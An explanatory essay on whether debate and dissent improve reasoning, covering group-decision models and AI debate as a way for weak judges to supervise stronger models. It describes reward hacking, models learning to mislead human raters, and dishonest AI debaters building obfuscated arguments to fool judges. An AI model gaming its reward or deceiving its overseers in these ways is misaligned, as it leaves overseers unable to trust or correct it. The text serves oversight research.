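# Whether debate and dissent improve reasoning in AI systems and in human decision-making

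## What the question is and what would count as an improvement

Debate and dissent test a conclusion by having someone argue against it. Courts hear opposing parties, journals ask referees to criticise manuscripts, and some organisations appoint a member to attack a plan before they adopt it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and researchers have since studied whether argument makes AI systems more reliable. They disagree about how much debate and dissent help, and why. Disagreement may help any reasoner with limited knowledge and computing power. The benefit may instead come from the way human minds work, from people's liking for a fair hearing, or from collecting more than one answer.

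### One question, four procedures

Suppose we want to know whether a forty-line calculation of the load a footbridge can bear contains an error. One engineer could read it and answer yes or no. Nine engineers could read it separately and vote. Three engineers could read it, compare their answers and reasons, change their minds if persuaded, and then vote. Or two engineers could argue opposite sides before a town councillor who could never have done the calculation. One says that line 23 uses the wrong unit, the other defends the line, and the councillor decides. The councillor may not need to follow all forty lines, because the engineers have narrowed the dispute to one, which a layperson may be able to judge.

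The procedure with the councillor is a *judged debate*, in which two debaters argue for different answers, or one defends an answer and the other attacks it, and a *judge* who knows less than they do decides. In AI research, the judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay calling for experiments on human judges, describes the basic form, in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a person reads the transcript and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Later versions loosen the roles. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution and the other, the critic, can agree with it or reject it.

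The engineers who compare notes and vote are doing something closer to *multi-agent debate*, in which several AI models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise. There is no judge, and no model has to take a side. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives a standard definition. Each of N models first answers independently. In every later round, each model receives all the answers from the previous round, including its own, and may change its answer. After T rounds, the most frequent answer wins. If T is 1, the procedure is an ordinary majority vote. Qian (2026) points out in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* that judged debate helps someone assess answers they may be unable to produce or verify, whereas multi-agent debate is a way of producing answers. Because their purposes differ, the success or failure of one is weak evidence about the other.

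*Dissent* is open disagreement with the view that most of a group holds or is about to adopt. It needs no judge or rounds. One engineer out of nine who keeps objecting to line 23 is a dissenter. The objection may be sincere, or it may come from a *devil's advocate*, someone assigned to argue against a view whatever they believe. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied both kinds in an experiment with 201 employees and managers. They created genuine dissent by putting people who already favoured different options into some groups of three and people who agreed into others. Separately, they had some groups use the devil's advocate technique and others not.

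An *adversarial collaboration* has a similar aim to these methods but shares little of their procedure, and it has no audience to persuade. Researchers who disagree run a joint study, after agreeing on the test and how to interpret it. Two engineers who disagree about the footbridge, for example, would choose a load test and write down what each possible reading would mean before either of them loaded the deck.

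### What "improves" can mean

Improvement most obviously means more correct verdicts, but it can also mean approving fewer wrong answers. Suppose a hundred bridge calculations need checking, and ten contain an error that would make the bridge unsafe. One checker passes all of them and is right ninety times. Another catches all ten faulty calculations but also rejects twelve sound ones, so it is right eighty-eight times. The first checker has the higher share of correct verdicts, even though it approved every unsafe design. Approving a wrong answer is called a *false acceptance*, and reducing false acceptances is a different goal from raising the share of correct verdicts. Elasky and colleagues score judges with a measure that gives equal weight to performance on right and on wrong answers, because plain accuracy can reward a judge who gives the same verdict every time.

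*Calibration* is the match between confidence and success. If a person is well calibrated, nine in ten of the claims they hold with 90 per cent confidence are true. A checker who called each of the hundred calculations "90 per cent likely to be sound" would be perfectly calibrated and would have found no errors. Confidence can also change when knowledge doesn't. In *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, Heath and Gonzalez (1995) found that people became more overconfident after interacting with other decision makers, and thought the most likely cause was having to explain their choices. AI debaters can be overconfident too. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged debates between different AI models. Both sides often put their own chance of victory above 75 per cent, so at least one of them must have overestimated its chance.

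People may also simply be more satisfied with a procedure. Legal theory has treated this as a separate aim since at least 1978, when the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker distinguished truth from justice as objectives of dispute resolution. They linked justice to adversarial procedure, where the parties control much of the evidence, and truth to inquisitorial procedure, where a central decision maker controls it. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, found that the public broadly makes the same association, linking adversarial procedure with procedural justice and inquisitorial procedure with factual accuracy. So somebody can prefer a debate without believing that it finds more errors. That preference matters to a court, which needs the losing side to accept its decisions, but it isn't evidence that debate makes answers more accurate.

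### Why AI made the question practical

A *language model* is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and can write replies to questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, uses the term "general-purpose AI" for systems that can do many kinds of task, and language models are the best-known kind. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question, and researchers can hold a vote among copies of a single model.

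A *stronger* model is one that does better at the task in question. In one of the pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debating model solved 62.5 per cent of a set of abstract puzzles by itself, and the judging model solved 12.5 per cent.

Developers improve models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on how the reward is set. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a program can compare the model's final answer with the key, which is training on checkable answers. An essay or a piece of strategic advice has no key, so developers rely on people's opinions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes training on human ratings, in which people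 evaluate a sample of outputs and a second model usually learns to imitate their evaluations. The second model then supplies the reward, because asking people every time would cost too much.

An *AI judge* is a language model that evaluates another model's output without any human involvement. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) collected eight separate verdicts on each solution from a weaker model and averaged them, so a solution with six favourable verdicts scored 0.75.

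Ratings and verdicts only approximate what developers want, so a model in training can learn to score well with its judge without doing the task better. This is called *reward hacking*. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, attributes it to measures that capture human aims incompletely. Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and the score used in training. Roughly, they found that raising the score increased approval but left correctness unchanged.

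Judging a model's work gets harder as the model becomes more capable. *Scalable oversight* means methods by which people or weaker models can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A talk titled *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experimentation, whose reader does not understand the science and so cannot tell a good report from a plausible one. Whether debate helps such a reader matters to developers because they need a source of reward for training. If the reader can spot errors with two opponents arguing that they would miss alone, debate could supply a usable reward on tasks that have no answer key.

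Oversight also changes which improvements matter most. Elasky and colleagues argue that a false acceptance does more damage in training than a false rejection, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds reward from a good answer. A court has reason to seek the judge's satisfaction, but here it is close to a hazard, because a model that hacks its reward has learned how to satisfy its judge.

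Debate would be most useful on questions nobody can answer, but on those questions nobody can tell whether it worked. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes starting with questions to which the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. The wrong answer must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The judge must also be able to check something, so a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw would be worthless. In a common design, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can quote from it, and the judge, who has not read it, must decide which answer to a question about the story is right. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems instead. They kept the answer key out of the debate training and used it only to check whether accuracy rose with reward.

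### Compared with what?

A finding that debate helped means little unless we know what debate was compared with. A single answer is the easiest alternative to beat, because three debaters over three rounds write nine answers, and nine attempts followed by a vote would often beat one even if no debater read another's answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) therefore compared a debate of that size among small language models with nine separate answers from the same model, and the advantage debate had shown over a single answer disappeared. This is a *compute-matched comparison*, in which both methods use the same number of answers or the same amount of generated text. The matching is still open to dispute, because the two methods wrote almost equal amounts of text, but debaters also have to read one another's answers, and with that reading included the debate processed 3.4 times as much text.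 *Debate or Vote* (2025) also separates the effect of collecting several answers from the effect of letting models communicate, using a simple majority vote to measure the effect of collecting answers alone.

The natural comparison for a judged debate is the same judge without the debate, either solving the problem from scratch or seeing a proposed answer with no argument attached. Either comparison can make debate look more effective than it is. If the debaters have read a document that the judge has not, almost any quotation from it will help, so the judge may do better only because of the added information, even if having the debaters oppose each other did not help separate good arguments from bad.

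*Consultancy* is meant to deal with that by giving the judge expert help from a single adviser, who argues for one answer unopposed. Experimenters usually assign the adviser's side at random. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, consider this a weak comparison, because half the time the judge hears only a case for the wrong answer, so hearing both sides should do better. In *open consultancy*, which Elasky and colleagues use, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. That is fairer to the adviser, but if today's models mostly choose the true answer, a judge who believes everything the adviser says will score very well while having no protection against one who lies.

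Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer to measure how much an adviser gains by being honest. They take the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gives the adviser's answer when the adviser argues for the truth, and subtract the logarithm of the probability when the adviser argues for a falsehood. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. If the judge believes every adviser equally, the difference is zero, however often the judge is right.

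### Four explanations

According to the *general account*, disagreement improves reasoning in any reasoner with finite knowledge and computing power. Such a reasoner can't examine every consideration, and an opponent with a reason to look for what it missed will direct its attention to where an error is most likely. Because the benefit comes from these limits, an AI system that has them should benefit too.

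The *human-specific account* has two versions. In the cognitive version, debate works because people examine other people's arguments more severely than their own, and an opponent supplies the missing scrutiny. A machine with different faults might gain nothing from debate. In the preference version, people like a procedure that gives each side a say, and they trust its results. Debate could then seem to improve decisions without making them right more often.

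On the *independent-answers view*, most of the benefit credited to debate comes from pooling separate answers. People or models working separately tend to make different mistakes, and a vote cancels many of them before any discussion. The discussion that follows adds little, and may do harm if it leads the participants to the same mistake.

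## The view that disagreement helps any limited reasoner

John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of the general account in 1859, in the second chapter of *On Liberty*. Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes that they can't be wrong. The silenced opinion may be true, or contain a part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is wholly false, people who never have to answer it will hold the true view as a prejudice, without knowing the grounds for it. Mill wrote that our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". The remark about prejudice concerns people, but the main premise, that a reasoner can be wrong without knowing where, applies equally to machines. Later arguments keep this premise without relying on claims about human psychology.

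### Errors that cancel

Suppose two people guess a quantity whose true value is 100, and one says 90 and the other 120. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. The average of the two guesses is 105, and its squared error is 25. The difference of 225 is the spread of the guesses, because each lies 15 from their average and 15² is 225.

The sum always comes out this way. Call the truth $t$, the guesses $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and their average $m$. Each error has two parts, $s_i - t = (s_i - m) + (m - t)$, and squaring it gives

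$$(s_i - t)^2 = (s_i - m)^2 + (m - t)^2 + 2(s_i - m)(m - t).$$

Now average over all the guesses. The last term disappears, because the distances above and below an average sum to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

$$(m - t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - m)^2.$$

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the spread. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995) derived this *ambiguity decomposition* for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, and pointed out that it holds for any other kind of predictor. If both guessers say 120, the spread is zero and the average is exactly as wrong as each guess. Likewise, averaging identical networks is no more accurate than using one of them.

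*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), a study of teams of AI forecasters, notes that the same relation holds not only for squared error but for a family of error measures, including the logarithmic score common in forecasting. For majority votes, the classical result is Condorcet's jury theorem.

The formula compares the group with its average member, and the best member may do better than the group. If the true value is 100, guesses of 98 and 120 average 109, so anyone who knew whom to trust would have used the first guess alone. The formula also doesn't imply that a group should try to disagree more. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, stresses that the average error and the spread depend on the same guesses, so changing one generally changes the other. If guesses of 90 and 120 become 90 and 150, the spread rises from 225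 to 900, but the average squared error rises from 250 to 1,300, and the group's squared error rises from 25 to 400.

Krogh and Vedelsby ran into this trade-off. They trained five networks to approximate a simple function from 200 examples, and tried to make the networks differ by hiding a separate set of examples from each. With 40 examples hidden from each network, the group's error was about the same as with none hidden. In other experiments, hiding examples sometimes lowered the error and sometimes raised it. Presumably, hiding examples made the networks disagree more but also gave each one less to learn from.

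Krogh and Vedelsby had more success using disagreement to choose training examples. The spread of a group's answers can be measured without knowing the truth, and since a squared error can't be negative, the members' average squared error must be at least as large as the spread. Wide disagreement therefore guarantees that some members are badly wrong, though members who agree may all be wrong too. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks, each time adding the example, out of 800 candidates, on which the networks disagreed most. These networks learned significantly better than networks given random examples. Proponents of the general account hope that an opponent will help in much the same way.

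### Finding an answer and checking one

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that nobody could make a fifth power by adding up fewer than five smaller fifth powers. The claim survived for almost two hundred years. Then in 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin, searching by computer, found that

$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5.$$

Anyone with a calculator can confirm this in a couple of minutes. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, so the person who reports it doesn't need to understand why the claim seemed plausible or know the correct theory.

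"Every line of the footbridge calculation is right" is also a general claim. An engineer can refute it by showing that line 23 uses the wrong unit, even if they can't work out what load the bridge can bear. Whoever receives the objection then has one line to check instead of forty. This doesn't help a reasoner with unlimited time, which could check every line itself, but a limited one might otherwise never find the error. Complexity theorists have proved results about how much checking a debate could save a weak judge.

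This asymmetry doesn't always help debate. The counterexample to Euler's conjecture is easy to check, but finding it took a computer search, so a critic may need as much ability as the person who proposed the answer. Some claims are also easier to confirm than to refute. One example is enough to confirm "There is a cheaper design that would hold", but refuting it is very hard. And many questions that people would like debate to help with, such as whether a policy will raise wages, don't have counterexamples in this sense. A critic can only offer considerations, which somebody then has to weigh. Even with the footbridge, the critic makes the councillor's task easier only if the councillor can tell a real unit error from an invented one. A critic who can raise convincing false alarms may leave the councillor worse off than before.

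### Groups that settle too soon

A group can also waste its members' effort by having them all try the same thing. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a community of chemists who have two methods for finding the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that the first method is more promising, so each chemist sensibly adopts it. If only the second method would have worked, the community never finds the structure.

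In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds with $n$ people working on it is $p(1 - e^{-kn})$. Here $p$ is the best chance the method could ever have and $k$ is how quickly it responds to effort, so early recruits add a lot and later ones add little. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. With $N$ chemists altogether, the best number to put on the first method is then

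$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}.$$

For twenty chemists, with $p_1 = 0.6$ for the first method, $p_2 = 0.3$ for the second, and $k = 0.2$, the formula assigns about twelve chemists to the first method and eight to the second. The community then has a 78.5 per cent chance of success, compared with 58.9 per cent if all twenty use the better method.

Kitcher suggests that ambition could lead some chemists to choose the worse method. Suppose there is a prize for the discovery, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. As more chemists crowd into one method, each has a smaller chance of the prize, so some will do better by switching to the other. With the numbers above, they settle at fifteen and five, and the community's chance of success is 76 per cent, close to the best possible. This doesn't always work. If a method needs a critical mass of people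 before it produces anything, a chemist who switches alone gains nothing, and a large community of prize-seekers can get stuck on the first method just as the high-minded chemists did.

In Kevin Zollman's simulations, published in 2007 and 2010, scientists have to learn the odds that Kitcher's chemists already know. In each round, every scientist tests whichever of two options currently looks better to them and shares the results with the colleagues they are connected to. One option succeeds slightly more often than the other. Early beliefs change easily. A scientist whose opinion is equivalent to having seen two successes and two failures expects the option to succeed half the time, and three more failures lower that to 29 per cent. After 500 successes and 500 failures, the same three failures would make almost no difference.

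An unlucky run of early results can turn a whole community against the better option. Once nobody believes in it, nobody tests it, and the mistake becomes permanent. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections between scientists got the right answer more often, although more slowly, because bad luck in one part of the network didn't reach everyone at once. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a university lecture on this work, concludes that more communication isn't necessarily better. Starting the scientists off with extreme, stubborn opinions had a similar benefit, but when Zollman combined stubbornness with few connections, the scientists kept disagreeing and never converged on the truth. These results are disputed as practical advice, and some other modellers think that cutting communication is a poor recommendation for real communities.

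Gabriel and O'Connor built confirmation bias into the same kind of model, in work they return to in *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning 2* (2026). They represent this psychological tendency with one number, $t$. When a simulated scientist receives a colleague's results, it calculates how probable it would have thought them beforehand. Its chance of accepting them is that probability raised to the power $t$. If it would have given the results a 5 per cent chance, it accepts them 22 per cent of the time when $t$ is 0.5 and 5 per cent of the time when $t$ is 1. When $t$ is 0, there is no bias and it accepts all results. It always accepts its own data, whatever the value of $t$.

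The two options succeeded 50 per cent and 49.9 per cent of the time, so it was hard to tell which was better. Across many sizes and shapes of network, more bias led more groups to agree on the better option because, much as in Zollman's simulations, somebody kept testing the option the others were about to abandon. The bias also slowed agreement, sometimes dramatically, and on easy problems it made little difference because most groups succeeded anyway. Gabriel and O'Connor then tried a harsher rule, under which scientists throw away any result they consider too improbable. Groups now split into camps that could no longer influence each other, and with a strict enough cut-off, fewer scientists ended up with true beliefs. In a talk at LSE, Zollman described a related model in which biased scientists outperform unbiased ones, but small changes to the community's social structure can take its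 performance from excellent to abysmal.

The simulated scientists benefit from stubborn colleagues only because each scientist always tests whichever option currently looks best. A learner that reserved some trials for the less promising option, or a funding body that paid for tests of both, could get the same exploration without anyone being unreasonable. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a review of such mechanisms, argues that many of them work by keeping a group's solutions varied for longer before it reaches consensus. Disagreement, noisy communication and sparse networks can all do this.

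### Whether diversity beats ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page made the boldest claim of this kind in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They reported that a randomly selected team beats a team of the best individual performers, and they offered a simulation and a theorem as support. Romaniega illustrates the theorem's problem solvers with a small example that has four possible solutions. Given one of them, each solver either improves on it or leaves it alone.

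| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 has the best average score over the four starting points, 3/4 against 11/16 for each of the others. Starting from a, though, it gets stuck at b, and so would ten copies of it. Solver 2 can move from b to c, and solver 1 can then finish from there.

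The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two solutions can have the same value, because solvers may then swap one for the other and never reach the best one. Once that is fixed, the assumptions more or less contain the conclusion. In Thompson's example with six solvers, the "diverse" team wins because it contains all of them. Fifty solvers drawn at random, with repeats, will almost certainly include all six, who by assumption can always find the best solution together. The best fifty from ten thousand draws will almost certainly be copies of one solver, who by assumption can't always find it alone.

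In the simulation, the solvers search 2,000 points for the highest value, each using its own sequence of three step lengths. Thompson reproduced the finding that ten random solvers beat the ten best. But the teams she assembled to have the greatest possible diversity, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Thompson concluded that randomness explained the result.

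Defenders of the theorem have replied. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* dismisses Thompson's mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but grants that the point about randomisation is valuable. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* argues that diversity is the cause, and that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure it. Romaniega sides with Thompson and says that, in the example above, a team without solver 1 can't outperform solver 1. On the averages, that is wrong, because two weaker solvers can beat a stronger one if they get stuck in different places. Solvers 2 and 3 together get from a or b to c, and score 13/16 against solver 1's 12/16.

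Such examples don't show how often this happens elsewhere. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that random teams tend to be more varied than expert teams when the problem has many false peaks and there are many possible ways to search. On smoother problems the advantage can disappear. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when. The theorem also assumes that every solver recognises an improvement and that nobody ever makes a solution worse. Kitcher likewise assumes that the chemists can tell whether an answer is correct as soon as they have it, so neither model accounts for the effort of checking.

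### What an exchange of arguments would have to add

These arguments give good reason to think that varied answers and independent checks help any limited reasoner, as long as the errors differ and someone can recognise a correction. In a debate, the participants also hear one another's reasons. Suppose the true value is 100, and the guessers who said 90 and 120 talk before anyone averages their guesses. If they compromise on 105, their average squared error falls from 250 to 25, but the group's answer is the same as it would have been without talking. If the first guesser gives way and both say 120, the group's squared error rises from 25 to 400. If they notice what each of them overlooked and settle on 98, it falls to 4. Talking improves the group's answer only if good reasons tend to move people further than bad ones, and the decomposition gives no reason to expect that.

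The simulations don't settle this, since Zollman's scientists exchange data but not arguments. They also don't settle whether opposing interests help. Kitcher's prize-seekers compete by trying different methods, and none of them gains by attacking another's work. A debater rewarded for winning has as much reason to hide their own mistakes as to search hard for the other side's. Mill thought that experience alone could not correct our errors, and that people need discussion to learn how to interpret it. That claim is stronger than any of these models can support, and it leaves open whether a single reasoner, such as an AI model prompted to question itself, could supply both sides of the discussion.

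## How a debate could let a weak judge supervise a stronger AI

Unlike Kitcher's and Zollman's models, the theory of judged debate assumes that the judge can't recognise the right answer, that the debaters exchange arguments, and that each debater wants to win. Researchers have still proved theorems about which questions such a judge can settle, and these theorems are the most precise form of the general account.

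### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defines a game in which two AI debaters receive a question and each state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true things. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so neither benefits from helping the other. The debaters train by playing this game many times, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. After training, a user can take the first answer without running a debate, because training has favoured answers that survive attack.

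The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they treat as something to test in each setting. They illustrate the game with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which the judge likes because it is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Each statement answers the one before it, and nobody lists all the merits of the two places. If Alice gives up on Alaska and suggests Hawaii, she loses. All the possible objections and replies form an enormous tree, and the debate follows one path through it. If both debaters always choose their best reply, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching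 them play and counting the score.

A sum shows how checking one path can be enough. Suppose Alice claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 51,207, when the true total is 51,200. The judge has time for a few additions but not for a thousand. Alice must give a subtotal for each half, and the judge checks that the two add up to her claim. If they do, at least one of them is wrong. Bob, who has added up the numbers himself, names a wrong half, and Alice must split its 512 numbers into two groups of 256 and give a subtotal for each. After ten splits, they are arguing about a single number. Alice has had to say that it is 57, but the judge looks at the list and sees 50. The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number, while adding up the whole list would have taken 1,023 additions. A million numbers would need only twenty splits. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob would have had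 no false subtotal to name, and the judge would have found her final number correct whichever halves he chose.

### What a second adviser adds

To work out how far this method reaches, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in *polynomial time*. This means the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. A program whose steps doubled with every extra symbol would soon take too long to be useful.

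With one adviser, this judge can check the yes answers to questions in the class NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every yes has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. One example is whether sixty wedding guests can sit round a table with no two enemies side by side. Finding an arrangement may be very hard, but the adviser only has to present one, and the judge can then check each pair of neighbours.

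If both debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves is typically such a question. One winning sequence of moves doesn't prove that the first player can force a win, because the other player might have moved differently, and a complete plan with a response to every possible move could be far too long to check. But two perfect debaters can settle the question by playing the game in front of the judge. If the first player can force a win, the debater who says so will win.

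If $H$ is the judge's final check, a debate of two statements about a question $q$ settles whether

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

that is, whether Alice can make some statement $x$ that survives every reply $y$. Longer debates add more alternations of "there is" and "for every", and the judge can reach all of PSPACE if the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE contains NP, and complexity theorists believe that it is much larger. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. What they take from it is that, in principle, the debaters' ability could set the limit on what debate achieves, and the judge's ability need not.

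The judge may not have to read much of the debate either. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits, or single yes-or-no digits, that a judge must read. In their method, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob names one step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's result for that step, and the two earlier results it depends on. Picking out one step from about a million takes 20 bits and each result takes one, so the judge reads 23 bits in total, or 33 for a billion steps. The judge can't do much better, because if the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. Alice still has to write out the whole computation and Bob has to find the error, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both have unlimited computing power.

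### An early test with hidden digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in prose, so Irving and colleagues tried the game on pictures of handwritten digits. Two players could see the whole picture, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they uncovered. One player announced the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they then took turns uncovering six pixels in total. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the player defending the wrong digit could choose misleading ones. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted the uncovered pixels better.

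| Pixels uncovered | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest player wins, liar commits to a digit | Honest player wins, liar need not commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The judge had to choose among ten digits when working alone, but between only two in the debate. This didn't make the honest player's task easier, because Irving and colleagues ran a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted a win for the liar if it won any of those games. The last column shows how much the results depended on making the liar commit to one wrong digit. Without that rule, the liar won whenever the judge chose any wrong digit.

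The experiment showed that honesty was usually the better strategy with this judge. It didn't show that opposition helped, because the comparison used random pixels, while the honest player could choose revealing ones. An honest helper choosing all six pixels alone would presumably have done even better. The players were also untrained search programs that had full access to the judge and tried out 10,000 continuations before each move. The judge's remaining mistakes clustered in a few places. For instance, it was easily convinced that a 5 was an 8, because the players could uncover only pixels with ink on them, so the honest player couldn't point to the gap that distinguishes the two.

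### Flaws that neither side can find

When Alice split her sum, Bob could always work out which half was wrong. A debater with unlimited computing power could find the false step in any flawed argument, but real debaters can't always do so. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that when people debated physics questions under similar rules, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew had a false conclusion, although neither knew which step was false. This is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

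Suppose the question is whether a number hundreds of digits long is prime, and it is the product of two huge primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some number X and none above X either. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but identifying the false one each time the range is split would amount to factoring the number, which may be impossible in practice. If the honest debater guesses, the debate will almost certainly end at a range that has no factors, and the judge will side with the dishonest debater.

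Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool anyone for long, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor proves little. The physics arguments were harder to expose. To build one, the dishonest debater chose a relevant claim that would probably be true if the dishonest answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if that answer were wrong. The debater argued for the claim, used it as support, and repeated the procedure. After enough repetitions, the argument contained several false claims that sounded just like true ones, enough to support a false answer.

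An honest argument with many steps that all have to be right can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one with a hidden error, because a dishonest opponent can say that there must be a mistake in it somewhere. In both cases, one debater says that the argument is sound, the other says that it contains an error they can't locate, and nearly every step the judge examines is correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would find a flaw if there were one, either because the argument is short enough or because it takes many flaws to overturn it. They also pointed out that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent sure of a claim even when they could never write out an argument for it that a layperson could check.

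### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes preventing obfuscation by not letting Alice rest her case on large unsupported claims. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and gives Alice instructions to find the relevant studies, leave out any with a clear methodological flaw, and analyse the rest. She follows them and writes down every step. Wherever a step calls for a yes-or-no human judgement, she also states how likely a person is to say yes. For example, she might leave out one study and estimate a 75 per cent chance that a person would see a clear flaw in it.

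Bob reads along and can stop the debate at any step. If he stops it here, human raters consider only that study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 per cent, and otherwise Bob wins. If he never stops it, Alice's conclusion stands. Because every step is small enough for Bob to assess, he can find a mistake by checking them in order. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They call the method *doubly efficient* because the debaters' work stays manageable and the judge's stays much smaller. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, as long as small shifts in people's answers can't add up to a large change in the conclusion.

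The number of human judgements needed can be large without growing. Even if a small shift in the raters' answers changes the probability of the conclusion by no more than the size of that shift, the constants in the published protocol require roughly twenty million samples of human judgement on the disputed step. A practical version would presumably accept much rougher estimates.

The method also loses the main advantage of the sum example, where most of the argument did not have to be stated. A debater defending a large computer program would have to document every part in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The theorem assumes that such a complete argument exists, that a patient person could check all of it, and that both debaters can predict human judgements very accurately.

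### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brings back the splitting of claims but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw, only to give sensible probabilities.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks it is that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks her answer into subclaims that together would establish it.
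3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. She breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and they repeat the process. If Bob's new probabilities don't fit his earlier one, Alice gains when she has named the direction of his error correctly and loses when she has named the wrong one.
6. A person judges the last small claim, which settles the final bet.

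Suppose Alice supports a false answer with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob had to name the false one, and he would have been wrong nine times out of ten. Now he can say that the answer is false and that each subclaim is 90 per cent likely to be true. Alice may bet that his estimate is too low for one of them. She gains 0.1 if the judge finds that subclaim true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is the false one. Her average gain is $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$, so obfuscation no longer gives her an advantage.

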